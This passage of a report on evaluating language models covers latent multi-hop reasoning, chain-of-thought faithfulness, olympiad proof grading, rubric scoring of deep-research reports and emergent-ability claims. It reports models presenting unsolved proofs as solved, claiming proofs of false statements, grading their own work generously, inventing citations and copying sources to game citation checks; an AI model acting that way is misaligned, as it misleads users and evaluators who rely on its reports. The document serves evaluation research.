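Every model was at or near chance on four steps. The figures for Opus and Gemini include gains from filler, which is text with no useful content, here the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Gemini's numbers are a little uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to write the start of its reply and count any response that included reasoning as wrong.

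The choice of facts also affected scores. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, a drop Greenblatt couldn't confidently explain.

In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao guessed that future models would still struggle with this, and set a test question: which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube? The answer is lead, with atomic number 82 (76 + 6). With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong on all 128 attempts.

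OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since moved the limit further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-step questions without writing out its reasoning. Sol did badly on all the problems tested, while Astra did well on some, passably on others and badly on the rest. The author chose the problems because they were instructive, so the results don't show Astra's overall success rate or how many steps it can reliably manage.

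Smaller models barely show this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to eight billion parameters from scratch and asked them to follow one link in a text and then give a birth year. Most scored close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The largest ordinary models reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens (word fragments) of background text to the input removed most of their advantage.

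### Whether written steps show how a model got its answer

Greenblatt's results are a reason for caution about reading a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. Gemini 3 Pro can answer nearly half of the two-step questions without writing out any steps, so the steps it writes for such a question may only accompany an answer it would have given anyway. Counting to 300 as filler also raised Gemini's accuracy by 14 points, though the numbers are irrelevant to questions about Nobel Prizes. Part of the benefit of writing out steps may therefore come from giving the model more text to compute over, regardless of its content.

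The four-step questions are evidence for the opposite conclusion. If a model is near chance when it has to answer at once but gets the same questions right after writing out its steps, then writing the steps helps it reach the answer. Testing a model both ways gives a rough idea of how much the written steps matter, much as a closed-book run does for search. The comparison has to be repeated for every new model, since Astra doesn't need written steps on some problems where Sol did.

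A more direct test is to change a step in a model's working, such as replacing 1989 with 1979 in the Moon landing question, and have the model continue from there. If it answers 10, the answer depended on the date in the text. If it still answers 20, either the answer came from somewhere else or the model corrected the date without writing the correction out. These two cases are difficult to tell apart, which is one reason even this kind of evidence is rarely conclusive.

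### Final answers and full proofs in competition mathematics

How a model came up with its answer matters less in mathematics, because a proof is valid or invalid either way. A grader who reads the whole proof is marking the argument, so mathematics competitions are a good place to compare marking answers with marking reasoning.

In early 2025, leading models matched top human competitors on contests such as the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) on which only the final number is graded. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USAMO, which requires complete proofs. Four graders with national-level olympiad experience scored the solutions out of seven points, with two graders marking each problem independently.

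The best model, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks.

Problem 5 shows how far finding an answer can be from proving it. It asks for every positive whole number *k* for which a certain fraction is a whole number for all *n*. The numerator is the sum of the *k*th powers of the binomial coefficients (the numbers in row *n* of Pascal's triangle), and the denominator is *n* + 1. For *n* = 2 the row is 1, 2, 1, so the fraction is (2 + 2ᵏ) ÷ 3, which equals 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

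A minute's arithmetic shows that odd values of *k* fail and suggests that even values work, so a solver can easily guess the correct answer, "all even *k*". The hard part is proving that every even *k* works for every *n*. The guess would get full marks if it were checked only against an answer key. Graders scored solutions out of 7, and no model averaged more than 0.3 on this problem.

The model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy a problem's condition, but gave the wrong final answer because it put only "2" in the box where models learn to place it. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed result.

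Stricter marking only partly explains the low scores, because olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems. The graders recorded the first mistake in each solution, which helps to separate the two effects. The most common mistakes were in logic, including unjustified leaps, while the algebra and arithmetic were mostly good. Models often checked a pattern on small cases and then treated it as general, which is good enough when only the final number is marked. They also almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved it.

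### How quickly the gap closed

By July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed Google DeepMind's score and said graders found its solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

At the 2026 IMO, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got all 42 points, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems, graded under a rule that gives seven points for a complete argument and nothing if any essential step lacks a proof.

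For the 2026 US olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, gives scores for proofs next to scores on final-answer contests.

| Model | Final-answer contests | Proofs, USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

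The two strongest models did better on proofs than on final answers. The final-answer figure seems to include Apex, a set of problems chosen because every model tested in August 2025 had failed them, so scores can't be compared directly across columns. But within each column the models faced the same problems, and their ranking differs between the two. Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on final answers and behind both on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, as the paper warns, though a drop of 31 points is hard to attribute to chance.

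Another MathArena test checks whether models claim to prove false statements, which final-answer marking doesn't check. Its builders took statements from the abstracts of recent research papers, made them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements and GPT-5.4 on 37.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 4.5%, so it claimed to have proved a false statement almost every time. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

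### Proofs that a program can check

A program checks every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, so the proof doesn't need a human grader. But the model has to write out far more detail than a mathematician would. In May 2026, the best score on MathArena's set of 41 research-level problems in Lean was 17.1%, partly because a single problem can take thousands of lines. Several stronger models have come out since.

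Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement in the question. For Problem 5 above, a formal version that asked only for a proof that odd *k* fail would be easy to prove but would leave out the hard half. *Magenta* (2026) guards against this in its solutions to the 2026 IMO. After Lean accepts a proof, a model compares it with the original problem and the written solution, and rejects the proof if the written argument contains something the formal one lacks. The method still depends on a judgement in ordinary language, but on a much narrower question than whether the whole proof is right. A former IMO medallist also marked the solutions.

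### What it costs to mark the steps

A program can grade any number of AIME answers at almost no cost. For *Proof or Bluff?*, four experts wrote the marking schemes and then graded 264 solutions twice, which came to 132 gradings each. Research-level proofs take even more work to grade. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that paid experts met for two days to grade the entries in the second round of First Proof, a set of ten research problems. The best model got six or seven right.

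Expert marks are also less repeatable than matches against an answer key. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions and had two experts mark them. The experts gave the same mark out of seven on 58% of the solutions and came within a point of each other on 85%. Their agreement, corrected for chance and weighted so that large differences count more, was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts that well.

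Using models as graders is the obvious way to save money, but it used to work badly. In 2025, o3-mini gave its own olympiad solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human graders had given them 0.9. The task is demanding. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) requires the grader to find the first incorrect or unjustified step, and a plausible-looking gap a few pages into a proof is easy to miss.

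Model graders have improved, but unevenly. On the 2026 US olympiad, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, the same score they had after human review. Opus gave its own proofs 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Opus's proofs 66.1%.

Adding more model graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares the official marks for NVIDIA's system in the 2026 IMO with marks from two sets of model graders, one built into the system and the other a separate jury. The official graders gave the system 30 points, and both sets of model graders gave it about 32. Both gave too much credit to its proofs for the same two problems, which had earned one point each from the official graders.

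## Why an answer key cannot grade a report, and what is used instead

An olympiad proof takes experts hours to mark, but it is either correct or incorrect. A report can't be marked that way, because it is a long answer in which the writer gathers, weighs and cites evidence to argue for a conclusion. People now request reports from deep research agents, which are language models that search the web and write up what they find. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says these reports range from 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens.

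### Where a single key breaks down

An answer key needs one right response, but most requests for a report have many. Sharma and colleagues describe an open-ended request from a person who wants to move into a growing field and asks what to consider. One report could compare industries by expected growth, and another could start from the person's savings and training. Both might be excellent and have hardly a sentence in common.

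A report's quality also has several parts that can vary independently. A report may cover the main considerations, get each claim right, cite pages that support its claims, weigh conflicting evidence, and tell the reader how certain it is. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial agents on how many supported citations their reports had and what share of their citations were supported. Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations, with 81% of all citations supported. Perplexity's averaged only 31, but with 90% supported. A reader who wants a broad survey would choose Gemini, while one who will rely on every reference would choose Perplexity, and a one-phrase answer key can't help either of them choose.

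A report can also reach a sound conclusion with poor support. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, written with help from medical experts. It measured how many of the experts' facts each report recovered and, separately, whether the cited text supported the claims. Agents based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts than the researchers' own small model, but the small model was competitive on the quality and support of its evidence, which a score based only on the facts would not have shown.

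Finally, some questions have no settled answer. Du and colleagues consider it almost impossible to establish a standard answer for a complex research question. Anyone who writes a key for a disputed question has to pick a side, so a report that sets out the dispute fairly gets a zero.

### Two reports with the same verdict

Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones, and the gold answer is "yes". Two agents each write ten pages in favour. Report A takes its cost figures from published contracts, and every citation checks out. It mentions that cold weather shortens the buses' range, but doesn't work out what this means for the town's routes. Report B covers winter range thoroughly, but cites two studies that don't exist for its cost figures.

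Against the key, both reports score 1 out of 1. The alternative is a rubric, a list of separate criteria with weights. The one below uses the scoring rule from ResearchRubrics, in which weights run from −5 to +5 and a judge marks each criterion 1 (satisfied), 0.5 (partly satisfied) or 0:

score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
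| Covers the cost of buses, chargers and replacement batteries | +4 | 1 | 1 |
| The cited sources support the cost figures | +5 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighs the evidence that cold weather shortens range | +3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Explains how uncertain future energy prices are | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites a source that doesn't exist | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Points out of 14 | | 12.5 | 4 |
| Score | | 89% | 29% |

None of the criteria mentions the verdict, so a report that recommends waiting three years for cheaper batteries could score 100%, even though it would score zero against the answer key.

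These scores depend on the weights the rubric's writer chose. If the penalty for an invented source were −2, report B would score 50%. The scores depend even more on whether the judge opens the citations. A judge who reads only the text of report B sees cost figures with references attached, gives it the five points and doesn't apply the penalty. Report B then scores 100%, higher than report A.

### How three benchmarks grade reports

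DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues matched the mix of subjects to 44,019 research requests that people had typed into a chatbot with web search, and specialists wrote the tasks. For the main score, a judge model does nearly all the work:

1. It reads the task and decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights.
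2. It writes criteria for the task under each of the four headings, and gives each one a weight.
3. It reads the agent's report together with a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
4. A program adds up the weighted scores and divides the agent's total by the sum of the two totals.

A score of 50 therefore means the judge rated the report equal to the reference, which Google's deep research agent wrote in 2025. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time tended to score everything high. But the division compresses the scale, so if the judge gives the reference 7 out of 10 on every criterion, even a perfect report gets only 10 ÷ 17, or 58.8.

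A separate check covers citations. A model extracts each statement and the web address cited for it, a program fetches the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. This would catch report B's invented studies. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, points out that this check doesn't test whether the page is trustworthy.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) grades reports on 132 tasks against 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task. Models and more than 400 hours of expert review turned articles by human experts into these criteria, which cover recall of information, analysis and presentation. A report passes a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, and numbers must match explicitly. The score for a task is the share of criteria passed, and the benchmark score is the average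 over tasks. An agent could find the expert's article online and copy from it, so a criterion scores −1 if the sentence that satisfies it cites a blocked article.

ResearchRubrics has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. One person drafts a request and its criteria, a second revises them with the first, and a third does a final review. These writers have strong technical backgrounds but aren't necessarily specialists in the subject of the request. Criteria with a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory. Some criteria cover things the request doesn't mention, such as side effects when the user asks the agent to explain a medical treatment.

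In 2026, the LongCat team scored its own agent and three commercial agents on all three benchmarks, using GPT-5.5 as the judge for the first two and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the third.

| Agent (model) | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
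| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |

The highest score on the official DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in mid-September was 55.99, and stronger models have come out since. Some agents have no score for some tasks, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

Scores have risen quickly on two of the benchmarks. In Sharma and colleagues' 2025 tests, the best agent scored 61.5% on ResearchRubrics with yes-or-no marking. In January 2026, Li and colleagues found that no system met half of the criteria in DeepResearch Bench II.

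Average scores hide large differences between their components. On DeepResearch Bench II, ChatGPT's agent scored 87.0 for presentation and 42.0 for recall of information, so its reports looked finished but missed more than half of the facts in the criteria. On ResearchRubrics, Gemini's agent scored 64.9 overall and 32.7 for citation quality.

### Cutting a report into short questions

One response to these problems is to use more answer keys. ProxyQA, a test of long-form writing, gives a model the text under test and asks it short questions with known answers. If the model can answer them from the text, the text must contain the information.

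*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar idea much further. A program builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each relation into a criterion, giving 44,102 criteria for 144 requests, or about 306 each. A breadth score measures how many of the main directions a report covers, and a depth score measures how far it follows each chain of facts. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, which penalizes imbalance. A report with 90% breadth and 40% depth scores 60%, compared with an ordinary average of 65%. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04%.

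Scores on checks of this kind track the content of a report. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 8,160 yes-or-no checks from 3,079 Chinese financial reports and grouped them under the questions that analysts usually answer. For an oil and gas producer, one question is what gives the company an advantage over its peers and whether that advantage can last. The checks for that question cover whether the report names the peers and gives comparable figures. Deleting the passages that answered one question lowered a judge's score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 and barely changed the scores for questions whose answers shared none of the deleted text.

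A list of expected facts can't cover claims its writers didn't expect. A report might satisfy all 306 criteria and also contain twenty false statements that no criterion mentions. In the terms of token F1, criteria written in advance measure recall. Measuring precision requires checking each claim in the report, as the citation check in DeepResearch Bench does for claims with a source. Report B would score well on recall and badly on precision.

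A rubric, like an answer key, is a set of discrete marks, and judging some of its criteria is close to answer matching. About 40% of the 4,014 criteria in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional tasks, specify a number, an event or a named document. For open-ended tasks such as recommendations, the criteria instead test whether the proposal meets the user's constraints, so different proposals can pass.

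The reliability of a grade depends on how much each criterion leaves to the judge. Wang and colleagues had two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, mark the same 989 reports. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71 on whether the required content was present. Across ten kinds of flaw in the arguments, the median agreement was 0.16, and even for faulty calculations it was only 0.29. When checking whether reports kept the qualifications in their sources, one judge flagged 341 questions and the other flagged 25, with eight in common.

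The checks and the flaw rules are both marked yes or no. Wang and colleagues suggest that the checks worked better because they state the conditions for passing, while the flaw rules leave the judge to interpret words such as "overstated". The two judges also ran with different reasoning settings on the flaw rules, which could explain some of the gap.

The yes-or-no marks still have to be combined into one score, and the weights can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in RubricAtlas under the standard weights, which count the less common analyses double. When the researchers counted only the analyses that most expert reports contain, GLM-5.3 moved ahead.

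### Do short-answer scores predict report quality?

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, describes tests of how well a system finds information as "one step removed" from report quality. An answer key might still be good enough for choosing between agents in practice, if those with the best BrowseComp scores also wrote the best reports.

Shao and colleagues provide some evidence by running several systems on both kinds of test. The short-answer score below is an average over SimpleQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and WebWalkerQA, a test of web browsing. The report score is an average over four benchmarks of long answers, including DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu is an eight-billion-parameter model that the researchers built from Qwen3-8B.

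| System | Short answers | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a basic search step | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| QwQ-32B with a basic search step | 33.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, deciding for itself when to search | 47.5 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu, after learning from GPT-5's examples | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, after further training with rubrics | 61.3 | 65.6 |

The two kinds of test put the five systems in the same order in eight of ten pairwise comparisons. Both exceptions involve the third row. When Qwen3-8B controlled its own searches, its score on SimpleQA rose from 52.6 to 70.5, but its score on DeepResearch Bench fell from 33.3 to 18.2. Someone choosing a search set-up by its short-answer score would have picked the one that wrote worse reports.

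Five systems are too few to estimate how strongly the two scores correlate, and four of them share a base model. The last short-answer score may also come from an earlier version of DR Tulu than the report score.

Shao and colleagues also gave report-writing tasks to search agents that other researchers had trained mainly on short questions. Search-R1 averaged 14.9 and ASearcher 10.3, well below the 36.5 of an ordinary Qwen3-8B with basic search. The comparison isn't exact, because both agents have seven billion parameters and neither cites its sources, which lowers their scores on one of the four benchmarks. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent also trained mainly on short answers, averaged 50.0, so such training doesn't always produce a bad report writer.

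Part of the problem may be that these agents haven't learned to lay out a report. WebThinker, an agent with 32 billion parameters, averaged 28.9 in its normal mode. The same model averaged 50.2 when the researchers ran it through its report-writing procedure, which plans and drafts the text in fixed stages. The lower score therefore understated what the model could do with some help.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on DR Tulu's training data. The first stage of training used 16,000 examples, some with short answers and some with long ones. When Shao and colleagues left out the long-answer examples, scores fell substantially on all the report benchmarks. When they left out the short-answer examples, report scores hardly changed, but 2WikiMultihopQA scores dropped noticeably.

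The second stage of training used only questions that call for long answers, yet it raised the short-answer average from 58.0 to 61.3. In this experiment, skill carried over more from reports to short answers than from short answers to reports. The experiment used a single small model, and larger models may behave differently.

The second stage trained DR Tulu to write reports, using a list of criteria for each question instead of an answer key. Another model searched the web and wrote the criteria based on what it found. As training went on, the model writing the criteria compared DR Tulu's latest attempts and added new criteria, including penalties for tricks such as copying a source word for word so that the citations would look accurate.

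### How well model judges agree with experts

Almost all of these scores depend on a judge model. Most tests of judge models use answers of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, a test built from texts that average about 9,250 tokens. It includes research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long solutions to problems, all with human judgments. For most of these, the test measures how often a judge model and the experts prefer the same one of two texts.

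Eight judges, including GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose between two texts, with and without a rubric or a reference text. Their accuracy averaged 56.4% over the 32 combinations, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%. Newer judges may do better.

| Material | Judge's accuracy without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from DeepResearch Bench, as plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% (rubric) |
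| Reports in their original layout, with tables and figures | 41.8% | 47.9% (rubric) |
| Whether a long solution reached the right answer | 54.9% | 81.7% (reference answer) |

Judges did best where they could compare the text with a right answer, which is still answer matching. The figures in the second row are low partly because the judges scored these reports one at a time, and giving two reports the same score counted as an error unless the experts had also tied them. The experts also graded these reports on logic, presentation and bias rather than on facts, so the row doesn't show how well judges spot false claims.

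Two examples show what a model judge can miss. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report spent about 12,000 tokens on simulating fields in general and only a few sentences on the user's problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of ten, while the human score was 5.87. In the other, a user asked about a feature called Streamable HTTP, and the report described a different kind of streaming with a similar name. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. *DEER* also warns that model judges may miss errors that only a specialist would recognise.

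Du and colleagues reported better agreement for their own procedure. Three experts each scored four agents' reports on each of 50 Chinese tasks. The judge model agreed with the experts on which report was better in 71.3% of pairs, compared with 68.4% agreement among the experts themselves.

The same study reports a 99.5% correlation between the judge's and the experts' average scores for each agent. This figure shows very little, because it comes from four agents whose quality differed widely. A plain prompt with no criteria reached 98.9% on the same measure while agreeing with the experts on only 58.9% of pairs. A weak judge can still rank a good agent above a poor one over 50 tasks, since its errors on single reports tend to average out.

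Repeated marking shows the same effect. Wang and colleagues had one judge model mark 100 reports a second time and estimated the typical variation at 4.1 points for a single report, but only 0.4 points for an agent's average over 98 tasks. So a leaderboard can be fairly stable even though the mark on any one report is unreliable.

### Changing the judge, the length or the reference

Changing the judge affects the scores more than the ranking. In RubricAtlas, GPT-6-luna scored reports 8.0 points lower on average than DeepSeek did, but agents more than two points apart under DeepSeek stayed in the same order. DeepResearch Bench first used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, and its leaderboard now has a version with GPT-5.5. In that version, the agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Grok all score about one point higher, in the same order.

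This makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, reports DeepResearch Bench scores from a third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A one-point lead over a score from another paper could come entirely from the difference in judges.

The wording of the criteria matters too. Sharma and colleagues compared judge models with nine human annotators on 303 reports, measuring agreement by F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partly satisfied" was also allowed, although some drop is expected with three verdicts to choose from.

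Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to three points. When a language model expanded the wording of the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points. The researchers think the longer versions changed the original meaning.

Longer reports tend to score higher. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini's and OpenAI's agents. Longer reports may deserve higher scores because they cover more of the required content, or the judge may favor length itself.

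Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation by lengthening 30 reports by 40% with either irrelevant passages or repeated paragraphs. Scores didn't rise detectably, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of less than about three points. It also didn't test the most likely form of padding, which is text that is on topic but has no substance.

Length also affects the judges' reliability, but not consistently. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell with length for reports in their original layout, for surveys and for long solutions, but not for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces. Presentation order could matter more. When the researchers swapped the two texts in each creative-writing pair, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its first choice in 78.7% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 10.6%.

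The reference has a large influence on grading, so the choice of reference matters. The DeepResearch Bench judge agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs with a reference and 66.6% without one. Wang and colleagues found that a typical expert report covered only 54% of the questions that analysts regularly answer in reports of the same type. To test criteria drawn from a single report, they kept only the questions found in one randomly chosen report for each type and scored the agents again. A different agent came first in 24% of these trials, compared with 7% when they kept the same number of questions at random. With three reports for each type, the leader never changed, and with ten, the ranking was almost the same as with the whole collection.

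DeepResearch Bench II takes the criteria for each task from one expert article, so an agent that answers the request well but makes different choices from that expert will lose marks. Averaging over 132 tasks removes some of this effect, but the score for a single task may largely measure how closely the agent's view of the subject resembles one author's.

### How far "cannot" holds

A single answer key is almost never enough to grade a report. If the request contains a question with one checkable answer, a grader can use the key to mark that answer, but not the rest of the report.

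An answer key made up of many separate marks can grade part of a report. Judges can decide fairly consistently whether a report contains the expected content, and a program can fetch the cited pages for a model to check. Together, these methods can assess much of a report's coverage and sourcing, and some of its accuracy. They can't yet assess how well it weighs conflicting evidence, on which two judges applying the same rules hardly agreed. More specific criteria might help. Wang and colleagues propose checks written for each question, such as whether a growth forecast follows from the figures in the report, but haven't validated them.

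Experts can judge every part of a report, but their judgments don't provide an answer key either. In the DeepResearch Bench study, experts disagreed on nearly a third of the report pairs. Their scores on 13 of the 50 tasks were so inconsistent that Du and colleagues excluded those tasks from part of their analysis. Some benchmarks still treat expert preference as the best available standard. GDPval, a test of professional work, uses blind comparisons between two pieces of work, with detailed rubrics serving only to guide them, according to *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026).

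More thorough expert reading also costs more. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for two readers on each of 640 documents, or less than $2 per reading. Those readers judged organisation, presentation and bias, and didn't have to check the facts exhaustively. A reader who had to find report B's invented studies would need to look up its references one by one.

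## How test design changes the conclusions drawn about capability

Suppose a company tests five models, each larger than the last, on multi-hop questions. By exact match (EM) they score 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, and a newspaper reports that models can now reason over several documents. That conclusion depends on how the test marks answers, how its builders chose the questions, how many questions there are, and how closely the test resembles the work readers have in mind. Changing any of these can change the conclusion even if the models stay the same. Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings changed when the answer options were removed, and *LiveBrowseComp* found much lower scores on questions about recent facts.

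### When steady progress looks like a jump

The five scores could come from steady progress. Exact match (EM) requires every token of the answer to be right, so MuSiQue's calculation for multi-step questions also applies to tokens. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets an answer of *L* tokens exactly right with probability *p*ᴸ.

| Chance that each token is right | EM, 1 token | EM, 5 tokens | EM, 10 tokens |
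|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% |

The company's models match the first five rows for a five-token answer. The chance of getting a token right rises by ten points each time, while exact match (EM) gains 5, 9, 16 and then 26 points. With one-token answers, EM would also have risen by ten points each time, and nobody would have noticed a jump.

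*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave such jumps their name, defining an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

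The improvement across those three scores looks much less sudden after a rough conversion to accuracy per digit. If an answer has three digits and the models get each one right independently, the scores imply per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Per doubling in model size, accuracy on whole sums rose by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two, while the implied accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points and then 13.

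Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in general form in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) and tested it on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, exact match (EM) scores jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly.

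"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, where other researchers had labelled by hand which results looked emergent. More than 92% of those results used either exact-match or multiple-choice marking. Multiple-choice marking can turn a small improvement into a jump in score. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks.

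A small test can also make a model look incapable of a task it can occasionally do. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on about nine in ten tests of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

### Do the jumps survive a smoother measure?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match is often the measure people care about. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 that earns partial credit is no use to them. He accepted that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when models would start giving exact answers, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Berti and colleagues add that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724,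 and a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

Both replies are about which measure to use. Stronger evidence comes from tests where the jump also appears under smooth measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues followed three models through training and plotted their scores against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On MMLU, the models stayed at 25%, the guessing rate, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they gave to the correct option, a smooth measure, followed the same pattern. The Brier score, another smooth measure, improved earlier, but Du, Zeng and colleagues argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

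The same experiment shows that EM doesn't always produce a jump. On TriviaQA, also marked by EM, scores rose steadily from the beginning. MMLU and the reading test RACE are both multiple choice, yet only MMLU had the flat stretch. Du and colleagues suspect that question difficulty explains the difference.

A jump on MMLU may also have little to do with the knowledge it is supposed to measure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small Qwen model, replaced its final layers with random values and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, changing only the random starting point. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to reply with a letter, and the other scored 25% or more. The split also appeared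 under a smooth measure of performance. A researcher who trained one model of each size, as is usual, could see a jump or a gentle rise depending on which group each model happened to fall into.

Large samples of models suggest that benchmark scores change gradually with model size. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks, which include MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, although scores sometimes rose and fell as size increased. The sample mixes models with very different training, which could obscure a jump within one family.

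*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not others. To check a claimed new ability, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing EM with a smooth score where possible, varying the prompts, and looking for an internal measure that starts to move before the visible jump. The newspaper's claim about several documents should be checked with at least a smooth score, because a model that had been improving at the same rate all along could also reach 59% by EM.

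### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Benchmarks often exclude questions that models can already answer when the test is built, as HotpotQA's hard split and SimpleQA did. This keeps a test difficult but distorts its scores.

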